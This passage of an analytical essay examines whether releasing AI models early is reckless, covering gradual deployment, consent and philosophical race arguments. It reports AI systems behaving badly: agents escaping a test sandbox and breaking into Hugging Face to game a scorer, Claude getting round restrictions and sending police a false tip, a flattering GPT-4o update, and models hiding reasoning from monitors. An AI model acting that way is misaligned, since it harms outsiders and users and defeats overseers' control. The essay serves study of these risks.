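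(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 5 per cent.

People who expect gradual progress think such slips are likely because developers will pass through a series of systems that are capable enough to try something but too clumsy to succeed or hide it. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, replied to an earlier version of the argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepted that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but argued that they can still learn about it from experiments and failures beforehand. Weaker systems that developers have good reason to trust might also help to watch stronger ones, so a hostile system would need to be more capable to succeed.

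The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel argues more broadly, from the history of engineering, that aeroplanes and Linux became safer mostly because people used them, noticed the failures and corrected them. He sees no reason why superhuman AI should be different, but Yudkowsky and Soares have given one. After a plane crash, there are still investigators, manufacturers and other planes. The analogy supports learning from AI systems whose failures people would survive, but it does not help with the first system whose failure could leave no one to correct it.

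The dispute depends heavily on whether the warnings will be visible, and recent evidence on this is discouraging. OpenAI looks for bad intentions mainly by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, but Pachocki reports that the company can rely on this less and less. Models mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, they have become better at manipulating it, and they can do more without writing anything down. These changes, together with models' ability to recognise tests, make the slips that gradualists count on harder to see. A long record of good behaviour in public use therefore cannot settle whether a capable model will be hostile, though none of this evidence shows that it will be.

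### The case against holding systems back

AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* tentatively argues that keeping the strongest models inside the company until developers are sure of them could be worse than releasing them sooner. The essay dates from late June 2026, when Fable 5 was offline because of the government's order.

The argument starts with a company using a new model for its own AI research, where the model helps to create a stronger successor. The successor might seize power only after its public release, but it would have got its aims earlier, from the model that did the research. By the time anyone considers releasing it, it may be able to fake good behaviour, influence the decision or escape, so a strict test at release would come too late. OpenAI admitted in September, in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), that it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive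 self-improvement, meaning AI that carries out its own further development.

Meanwhile, the delay widens the gap between what the company has and what the public knows. The eventual release is a bigger jump, so society has less chance to adapt step by step. Until then, the strongest AI serves only a few people, who may gain a great deal of power from it, and outside researchers cannot study it or use it for safety work. The author thinks that giving access to selected partners, as in Project Glasswing, would provide only a small part of the benefit. The author recommends that nobody delay public release without also slowing development and internal use. For models close to automating AI research, the author would prefer that the company release them publicly before using them for that research at all.

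The author concedes that once models can give serious help with a biological or cyber attack, delay probably reduces the risk of misuse in the short term, because it gives defenders a head start. Someone concerned only with misuse over the next few weeks or months therefore has good reason to hold a model back. The author considers the effect unclear over one to five years and thinks delay is probably harmful in the long run. The author also grants that a public model speeds up rivals, who can use it for their own research or train on its answers, and calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of release.

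That drawback also weakens the claim that gradual release gives society time. Mowshowitz says ChatGPT set off a huge increase in interest in language models and spending on them. People saw the technology early but then had less time before the next version.

The experience of 2026 also does not favour releasing models to the public before using them internally. Both Anthropic and OpenAI found serious misbehaviour when their own staff used a new model, and corrected much of it before anyone else had access. The author acknowledges this benefit but would rather have models start in settings where less is at stake than in AI research. A company could do both by trying a new model on routine internal work and keeping it away from AI research until outsiders have examined it.

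Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has moved towards gradual release for another reason. His company, Safe Superintelligence, planned to build superhuman AI without releasing any products first. In his interview with Patel in November 2025, he still saw the appeal of staying out of the commercial "rat race". But he now put more weight on releasing AI incrementally and in advance, because even people in the field find it hard to imagine much stronger systems, and reading an essay about one is not the same as seeing it. He said that even a company that went straight for superintelligence would release it gradually. He predicted that once AI felt powerful, companies would become much more paranoid about safety, and governments and the public would want to act.

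The part about companies looks right so far. By September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were both calling for a slowdown, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), although President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". But they became alarmed without a public release. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training in September after an agent escaped from a training environment. A developer that promptly disclosed such incidents could give the public some of the warning Sutskever wants before releasing the model.

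## What harm has testing at scale done so far?

Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have documented harm from testing at scale to people using their public products, for example when an update made ChatGPT flatter its users. They have also documented harm to outsiders, when AI agents broke into servers or misused websites during internal tests. Keeping a model from the public protects its potential users, but it did not protect those outsiders.

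### The flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and made it *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had not announced the change because it expected the effect to be subtle. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two accounts of the episode. At most that many people were exposed, since the update was live for only about five days.

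The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the checks OpenAI ran before launch. Automated tests covered maths, coding, personality and general usefulness. Safety tests mainly checked whether the model would help malicious users, but also covered its replies about suicide and health. Experienced staff talked to the model. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and habits with those of other users.

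The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the trial liked the new version. Some expert staff thought the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while but had no launch test for it. It launched the new version because of the good test and trial results, despite the experts' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

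The trial was a poor guide because it measured roughly what the model had learned to maximise. As one of the update's changes, OpenAI trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the update as a whole weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company then judged the result partly by the same kind of ratings. A larger trial would only have measured users' approval more precisely.

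OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and by Sunday could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, which removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The correction was quick, but neither account includes an estimate of how many people were harmed.

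### Distress among ChatGPT's users

One of the biggest lessons OpenAI took from the episode was that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07 per cent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

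OpenAI's chief executive had recently said that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, as Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, points out. Multiplying gives

0.0007 × 800,000,000 = 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and

0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people with signs of suicidal planning or intent.

The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* has the same two figures. They cannot be added together, because some people are in both groups.

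Both estimates are rough. When a condition is rare, even an accurate detector can flag more healthy people than ill ones. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one in 2,000 users without symptoms of psychosis or mania. Among a million users, it would raise about 500 false alarms, while OpenAI's estimate implies only 700 real cases. A detector can also miss people who are in distress but never mention it to a chatbot. OpenAI warns that small changes in its methods could change the numbers a lot.

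Even perfect figures would not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Psychosis and suicidal thoughts occur in every large population, so any service with 800 million users will have many who suffer from them. If 0.15 per cent of people would talk about suicidal plans in an average week with or without a chatbot, ChatGPT would have 1.2 million such users even if it had no effect on anybody. It would have more if distressed people were especially likely to turn to it, even if it usually helped them.

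The same 0.15 per cent is also compatible with serious harm, because the weekly share alone would not reveal whether ChatGPT was making 200,000 of those 1.2 million people worse. Measuring the effect would require comparing them with similar people who did not use ChatGPT, or who used a different version. OpenAI's estimates do establish that a very large number of vulnerable people depend on how the model replies.

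OpenAI was still working on better measures of how GPT-5 handled distress when it launched the model in the summer of 2025, according to the company's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). On 3 October it released an update developed with more than 170 mental health experts. The share of replies that met OpenAI's standards rose from 77 to 91 per cent on a set of over 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and from 27 to 92 per cent on a similar set about psychosis and other severe symptoms.

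OpenAI had picked those conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so the 27 per cent doesn't mean that most replies to such users were bad. It estimates that the update cut unsatisfactory replies in real traffic by 65 per cent in both areas, and by about 80 per cent for users who seemed emotionally reliant on ChatGPT. It did not give the starting rates, so we can't tell how many unsatisfactory replies remain. The standard is also somewhat uncertain, since the clinicians who graded replies agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

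The update came seven weeks after the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI compared it with, but almost three years after ChatGPT became public. OpenAI had long tested its models on suicide and self-harm, but it only then added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to the standard tests for every new model.

Meanwhile, some families had begun to blame ChatGPT for particular deaths. By the time OpenAI published its estimates, the family of an American high school student had sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT guided him to take his own life. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general did so on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave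 dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence.

OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. The states have not yet proved their claims. But a court can examine one person's conversations and history in detail, so the lawsuits may provide better evidence about causation than the weekly percentages do.

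### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in finding and exploiting software flaws, to learn what they could do and what safeguards they would need before release. It had deliberately reduced their usual safeguards and relied on isolated virtual computers to contain them.

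A research prototype did most of the damage. OpenAI (2026) said a week after its first disclosure that it had never intended to release this model. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already public (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing*, 2026) and played a smaller part.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the attack. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026):

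- In late May, agents in training reached the internet without permission. An internal team saw this happen, but the people who later led the security response did not learn how much it mattered.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity. The staff on call decided that the test could go on.
- On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal service, OpenAI opened a security investigation. It repaired the service and resumed testing.
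- By 8 July the agents had got out again. The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July.
- On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that someone had broken in.
- On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests. The next day it connected its own agents to the attack, and on 21 July it said so publicly.

OpenAI therefore did not know it was responsible until about a week after the attack peaked. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

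The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into an application belonging to a Modal Labs customer and an account on another service. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. These figures do not measure how many people the attack put at risk.

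At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems, investigated the most important week. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages through an improvised message board, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack. The public had no access to the prototype, but OpenAI was running it at scale, and agents that were supposed to work separately had pooled their efforts.

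The agents did all this to score well on a test of 898 exercises, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that the agents discussed, 93 per cent came from those 198. METR and Redwood found that the agents had already worked out how to produce answers without doing the exercises properly. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make those answers look legitimate. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check whether answers were legitimate, so the attack could not have raised their scores. OpenAI also found that it had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour in training, when agents received credit for tasks they had completed by getting round their restrictions.

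OpenAI called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident" on the day it took responsibility, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), and later called it a "warning shot". OpenAI shut down the prototype and restricted access to it, delayed its largest training runs, isolated test systems more strictly and put much more computing power into monitoring agents' written reasoning. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company, and other states had asked it to preserve documents.

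### Real websites and a false tip

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three similar incidents, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth, from January, which the company discovered only in August. An outside partner had built the tests in all four cases. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the tests were misconfigured and Claude could reach the real internet.

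Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the January incident. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, using an automatic filter to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found nothing else as serious. It also suspended outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

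Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes further cases. Claude had used a software flaw to run commands on an outside server, got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were significantly less severe than the earlier ones. It attributed most of them to persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not complete a task as given.

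In the best-known case, Claude sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a killing. On 18 July Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the site gave no description of the killer.

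Anthropic had tried to prevent such actions by telling Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company admitting that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

The website marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, and they called the delay "unacceptable". "Unsolved cases involve real victims, grieving families and investigators," they said in a statement quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Dmytro Syzov (2026) reported on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA that Anthropic had found the incidents in a review of its models' activity that began in July. The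 company is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It has also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

Haiku 4.5 had been public for nine months when it sent the tip. Anthropic had released it in October 2025 as one of its small, fast models, and it was not especially powerful. The mistake came from an unusual task, a gap in the instructions and a live internet connection, and the model's earlier release had not prevented it.

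### What the releases taught, and at what scale

OpenAI's two public failures did lead to better testing. After the GPT-4o update, it added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and decided that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even when user trials looked good. It also planned an optional early trial for people who want to give feedback, and promised to announce even subtle updates. From its work on distress, it gained a set of hard test conversations that it can run on every later model before release. Defenders of iterative deployment have lessons like these in mind.

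Public use also helped OpenAI notice the flattery within three days of starting the rollout, with feedback from a huge number of users. By contrast, almost eight weeks passed between its agents first accessing the internet without authorisation in May and the decision to stop the tests in July, and Anthropic took even longer to find the false tip. Users can complain about a reply they see, but a stranger whose website an agent has misused may not know that an AI was involved or which company to tell. Wide use does not always reveal problems quickly, though. Distress among users was much harder to detect than flattery, and OpenAI took years to measure it.

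It is less clear that the lessons required so many people. OpenAI's staff had sensed the problem with GPT-4o before launch, and a small trial with a direct measure of sycophancy would probably have confirmed it. To learn about users in distress, OpenAI did need a fairly large group. If its estimates are right, a trial with 10,000 users would include only about 15 people a week with signs of suicidal planning and seven with signs of psychosis or mania. Those numbers are enough to show that such conversations happen, but too small to judge how well the model handles them.

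A trial with a million users would include about 1,500 and 700 such cases, respectively. With 1,500 cases, the margin of error from chance alone is about 1.96/√1,500, or 5 per cent of the estimated rate. Testing on 800 million users instead would expose 800 times as many people but shrink that margin only about 28-fold (the square root of 800), and by then mistakes in detecting distress would cause far more error than chance. The million users would have to resemble the public, however. People who volunteer to test new software may be less vulnerable than average, and a company that selected users at random without telling them would be experimenting on them without their consent.

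## Is it wrong to test on people who have not agreed?

Calling wide release reckless means more than saying it does harm. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal laws in the United States, a person acts recklessly when he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" and so departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave in his situation. Someone who should have noticed such a risk but didn't is negligent. Someone who knowingly takes a large risk for a good enough reason is neither reckless nor negligent. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes the drafters' example of a surgeon who performs an operation that will very likely kill the patient, but reasonably thinks the patient has no safer chance.

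Negligence and recklessness are legal terms, but they also work as moral ones. OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users looks closer to negligence, because the company had no launch test for sycophancy and expected the update's effects to be subtle. Letting tests continue after an alert, as OpenAI's staff did before the attack on Hugging Face, is closer to recklessness, though how close depends on what they understood at the time.

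Developers of frontier models can rarely claim not to know the general dangers, since they publish long accounts of them. So whether they are reckless depends mostly on whether the risk is justified. The relevant factors are how bad the harm could be, what the release is for, and whether the developer could have achieved the same thing more safely. The Code's drafters admitted that no formula can decide this and left the judgement to juries.

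### Technology as an experiment on society

Some philosophers of technology offer more guidance by treating the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of operating it to judge its benefits and risks. Google Glass was experimental in this sense, while a new bridge of a familiar design is not. He starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. People can still change a technology early on, when they don't know what it will do to society, but by the time they know, they may depend on it too much to change it.

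Van de Poel's answer is to introduce the technology gradually, watch what happens and adjust, which is close to iterative deployment. But he thinks that whoever runs such an experiment has duties to the people in it. He derives 16 conditions from four principles of medical ethics:

- To avoid harm, the experimenters first use all other reasonable means of learning about the risks. They monitor the experiment while protecting privacy, are able and willing to change or stop it, contain the risks as far as is reasonable, and scale up in deliberate steps. They keep the set-up flexible so that society does not get locked in, and they avoid weakening society's ability to recover from surprises.
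- To do good, they need reasonable grounds to expect social benefits, and a clear division of responsibilities so that somebody learns from the results.
- To respect autonomy, they inform the subjects, get approval from democratically legitimate bodies, give the subjects influence over the experiment and let them withdraw.
- To be just, they keep vulnerable people out, give them extra protection or make sure they particularly benefit. They share hazards and benefits fairly, and they make harm reversible or, failing that, compensate for it.

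A stronger moral reason can override any of these duties, so a release that fails one condition is not automatically wrong.

The general release of a closed model can meet several of these conditions. It brings real benefits, and the developer can monitor the model and switch it off, which a developer of open weights cannot do. Anthropic also scaled up in steps, giving Mythos Preview first to its staff and then to selected partners. The GPT-4o update does much worse. OpenAI could have found the flattery with a direct test, it did not announce the change, and it had no special protection for users already in distress.

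Autonomy is the hardest principle for any general release to satisfy. Users can leave or complain, but they have no say in how the developer sets up the experiment or when it stops. OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when their models were ready for the public. In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, an essay in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, Linnet Taylor calls generative AI an extreme case of unregulated experimentation. She objects that much regulation makes individuals responsible for using AI safely, even though they are the subjects of the experiment.

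### What a medical trial would require

Medicine has had strict rules for experiments on people since the Nuremberg Code. The Code followed the Nazi experiments and made the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. The main international statement today is the World Medical Association's *WMA Declaration of Helsinki* (2024). It requires researchers to tell participants the aims, the likely risks, who is paying and who has a conflict of interest, to let them withdraw at any time, and never to put the search for knowledge ahead of their rights.

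OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update resembled a trial, but OpenAI itself designed the test, interpreted the results and decided to launch. In medicine, an independent ethics committee must approve the plan before the research starts. The committee must include at least one member of the general public, and it can suspend the research. Outside testers of AI models often have far fewer resources. Apollo Research, for example, had three days to examine GPT-6 Astra.

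Medical researchers must also reassess a trial, and stop it if necessary, when its risks turn out to exceed its benefits. Many trials have a separate committee that reviews results as they come in and advises the sponsor whether to continue, change or stop. The US drug regulator's draft guidance, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (FDA, 2024), strongly recommends such a committee when participants risk death or serious illness. US regulations require one only in emergency research where doctors cannot get consent from everyone. This requirement makes up for missing consent with more independent oversight. An AI developer that cannot ask everyone its product will affect could accept similar oversight.

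The Declaration also requires researchers to ensure treatment and compensation for participants harmed by the research. A family that blames ChatGPT for a death, by contrast, has to sue and prove its case against the company that holds most of the evidence.

### People who cannot opt out

The medical comparison fails when a risk is shared. A patient who refuses an experimental drug avoids its side effects. Someone who refuses to use a chatbot avoids its bad advice, but could still be harmed by an epidemic that another user starts with its help. Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police had not agreed to the tests that affected them.

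Castle Bravo, a thermonuclear bomb that the United States tested on Bikini Atoll in 1954, is a much worse example. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) recounts that the designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. The unexpected fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation and caused many deaths, though the number is disputed.

Requiring consent from everyone at risk would give each person a veto, however large the benefits to everyone else. People also cannot give informed consent to risks that nobody has identified yet. Martin and Schinzinger, who described engineering as a social experiment in 1983, proposed asking a group that represents the people at risk. Van de Poel points out that if the group must be unanimous, each member has a veto, which may still be too strict. If a majority is enough, some people bear the risk without agreeing to it, and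 it is doubtful whether this still counts as informed consent.

Philosophers who think people have a right not to have risks imposed on them face the same difficulty in everyday life, because even driving to work puts others at some risk. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two solutions. Either only risks above some threshold violate the right, or people may infringe the right but owe compensation. The paper describes serious practical problems with both and suggests that the difficulty may be fatal unless somebody can explain where the threshold lies. Only the threshold solution could apply to a risk of human extinction, since nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

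### The taxi and the bridge

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines that you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap. This would save five minutes, with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse, and Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks Sam Altman had even stronger reasons for restraint when OpenAI was about to release GPT-5. His argument runs roughly as follows:

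1. It is wrong to take a substantial chance of killing people for a benefit that is small by comparison, especially without their agreement.
2. Releasing ever more capable AI carries some chance that a system will take control and kill everyone.
3. That chance is far above any level we could reasonably accept, or at least the developers have not shown otherwise.
4. The people at risk have not agreed to it.

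So the leading companies are wrong to carry on as they do.

Häggström admits that the taxi differs from an AI release in three ways. Nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, the stakes are vastly greater, and the taxi driver asks for consent while AI developers do not. He thinks all three favour more restraint. The higher stakes do so less clearly than he suggests, because the possible benefits are also greater and could include a cure for cancer, not just five minutes saved.

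Premise 3 needs a threshold. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He does not rely on this figure, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses leads to notorious puzzles in decision theory. He instead cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who named the highest risk of extinction a person would accept from AI their *Faust parameter* and put his own at 2 per cent. Aaronson's reason was that AI might save humanity from other threats.

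Even someone who accepts a total risk of 2 per cent cannot accept that much from every release. If each release independently carries a 2 per cent risk, the chance of surviving n of them is 0.98^n, which falls below one half at the 35th. To keep the total risk of 35 releases at 2 per cent, each could carry only about 0.06 per cent. With several companies releasing several models a year, each developer's share of the acceptable risk would be very small.

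Häggström gives no threshold of his own, but he puts current risk levels well into double digits. His judgement is about the course of AI development, so it does not imply that GPT-5 by itself was anywhere near that dangerous. GPT-5 came out that August without a catastrophe, but this does not vindicate the decision to release it, just as a successful jump would not vindicate the taxi driver. Someone could still accept premise 3 for the most powerful future systems and reject it for most releases so far.

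Häggström therefore puts the burden of proof on the developers, which seems fair, since they create the risk and have the best evidence about it. He also cites developers who have acknowledged the risk. Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and in 2023 Dario Amodei put the risk at 10 to 25 per cent. A developer who believes such figures knows about the risk, so the only defence against a charge of recklessness is that the risk is justified. But Häggström also argues that present tests cannot show a highly capable system to be safe. If he is right, his burden of proof amounts to a ban on such systems until somebody invents better tests.

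### Are the risks worth taking?

Defenders of release can reply that companies also test ordinary products in use. Nobody required a decade of trials before the first smartphone, although its effects on society were uncertain, and doctors keep monitoring drugs after approval. This is a good reply for false alarms, clumsy advice and other modest harms that a developer can notice and fix. The burden of requiring a clinical trial for each software update would far outweigh the benefit. The reply does not apply to catastrophes, because it depends on developers being able to correct the product afterwards.

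Delay can also cost lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and ageing. In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 more years on average. If ageing stopped and everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, they could expect about 1/0.0007, or 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

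(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. If success would add only 20 years, the limit is 33 per cent.

The result depends on counting only the expected years of life of people now alive. The same formula would justify a treatment certain to kill 97 per cent of humanity if it gave the survivors 1,400 years each, since 0.03 × 1,400 is 42 expected years per person. Few people would accept that. The formula also leaves out future generations. In his note to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that a final judgement would have to consider other important factors.

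Another weakness of the surgery analogy is that patients decide for themselves whether to have an operation. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom in effect leaves the decision to a utilitarian planner and ignores what the patient wants, such as happy lives for their children. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent".

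Bostrom is right that delaying superintelligence could mean losing lives it would have saved, but the delay can still be justified. About 62 million people, or 0.8 per cent of humanity, die each year. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. In Bostrom's own models, which count years of life, waiting up to several years is often best when the initial risk is high and safety research is making progress. In many cases, he recommends developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. His argument is therefore weak support for rushing a dangerous system to the public. It better supports releasing an ordinary model with real medical uses and limited risks, because holding that model back may well do more harm than releasing it.

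Häggström accepts another common reply, that requiring everyone's consent would forbid most technology. This reply rules out giving each person a veto, whether the risk is ordinary or catastrophic, but it does not show that a company may decide alone. Häggström instead asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence.

Elected governments might give consent on the public's behalf, as they do when they license a nuclear power station. For ordinary harms this seems enough, provided the law also protects the minority who bear most of the risk. Van de Poel includes the conditions on withdrawal, vulnerable people and compensation partly to stop a majority from sacrificing that minority. For a risk to all of humanity, one country's government is not enough, because it has no mandate from anyone abroad.

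Even in a developer's own country, a government's failure to forbid something is poor evidence that voters agreed to it. Häggström thinks real consent would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it, and in August 2025 he saw no sign of either. Later that year, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. A petition is not a vote, but at least the people who signed it have clearly not consented.

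## Does "someone else will do it anyway" justify doing it?

A developer could concede that the people at risk have not consented, but reply that somebody else's system would expose them to the same danger. This is premise 4 of the race argument, that holding back does not lower the total risk and may even raise it. Philosophers debated this kind of excuse long before AI companies existed, mostly using weapons as the example.

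### George the chemist

In *Against Utilitarianism*, an extract from a 1973 book, the British philosopher Bernard Williams imagines a chemist called George who has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to work, which strains the family and harms their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George refuses because he opposes chemical warfare. The older man replies that he isn't keen on it either, but that George's refusal won't make the job or the laboratory go away. The job will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and will probably push the research harder than George would.

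Utilitarians, who judge an act by its effects on everyone's welfare, would tell George to take the job, because his family would be better off and the research would probably go more slowly. Williams doubts that this is right. He argues that utilitarianism leaves out the idea that people are responsible for their own acts in a way they aren't for anyone else's. He connects this idea with integrity, which George would find hard to keep if he spent his career on work he condemns.

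A cautious researcher with a job offer from a frontier developer is in much the same position as George. She thinks the technology may be catastrophic, but the company will fill the post anyway, perhaps with someone who worries less. The comparison works less well for someone who founds a new AI company, because George would fill an existing post, whereas a founder adds a competitor with its own investors, computers and staff.

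The older chemist's reply runs together three claims that defenders of AI companies also tend to mix:

- My act changes nothing, because someone else would do the same.
- My act makes things better, because I am more careful than whoever would do it instead.
- I am not to blame for what happens.

George's choice can't both change nothing and make things better. If he can hold the research back by taking the job, his choice affects the outcome and could also make it worse. Whether he deserves blame is a separate question, since people can do harm through an honest mistake or do good by accident.

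### When does an act change nothing?

In "It makes no difference whether or not I do it" (1975), the British philosopher Jonathan Glover points out that if "someone else will do it anyway" excuses a scientist who develops chemical weapons, it excuses almost anything, since somebody will always be willing to take a job as a hired killer or a torturer. But he judges acts by their consequences, so he has no grounds for calling an act wrong if it really makes no difference.

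Glover argues that most such acts do make a difference, though it is sometimes too small to notice. He imagines 100 armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. A week later they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the 100 bowls. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but the whole village goes hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the total harm, which is equal to stealing one lunch. Several developers who each speed up AI slightly could do serious harm in the same way, even if nobody could trace any of it to one company.

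Other differences come from side effects. A scientist who turns down weapons work can look for something more useful to do, his refusal may influence his colleagues, and he can campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite. Glover also considers a scientist who takes the job and works as slowly as he can without getting fired. That scientist would have to deceive people constantly, and the dishonesty might spread to the rest of his life. A researcher who joined an AI company to slow it down from the inside would have the same problem.

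Side effects do not always decide the question. Glover accepts that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to take the job. Williams likewise thought George's choice would set no precedent, because he was not in a public enough position. A frontier developer is in a public enough position to set one, since competitors, investors and governments watch what it does.

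Derek Parfit first argued, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), that an act which makes no difference by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. Suppose two men shoot someone at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him. Neither man made the victim's fate any worse, but together they killed him. In *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft, Parfit decided that "the mistake was mine". He still thought that the two men together act wrongly, but he now judged each man by what that man had reason to expect from his own act. On this view, if the men had agreed beforehand that both would shoot, each acted wrongly in agreeing, because agreeing made the other more likely to fire.

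The draft also distinguishes two situations that match the two halves of premise 4. In one, a person who refuses alone changes nothing. Parfit thinks this person should refuse if there is any chance that enough others will refuse too, because refusing can't hurt and might help. In the other, a person who refuses alone makes things worse, and so has to predict what the others will do. A developer who says only that holding back makes no difference has therefore given a reason to hold back. To justify going ahead, the developer must add that restraint would lose it something, such as revenue or influence, and that this loss outweighs the chance of others joining in.

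If there is no such chance, Parfit's reason for refusing no longer applies. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a post on a philosophy blog, calls it sensible to stop trying to cooperate when everyone else is certain to go ahead whatever you do.

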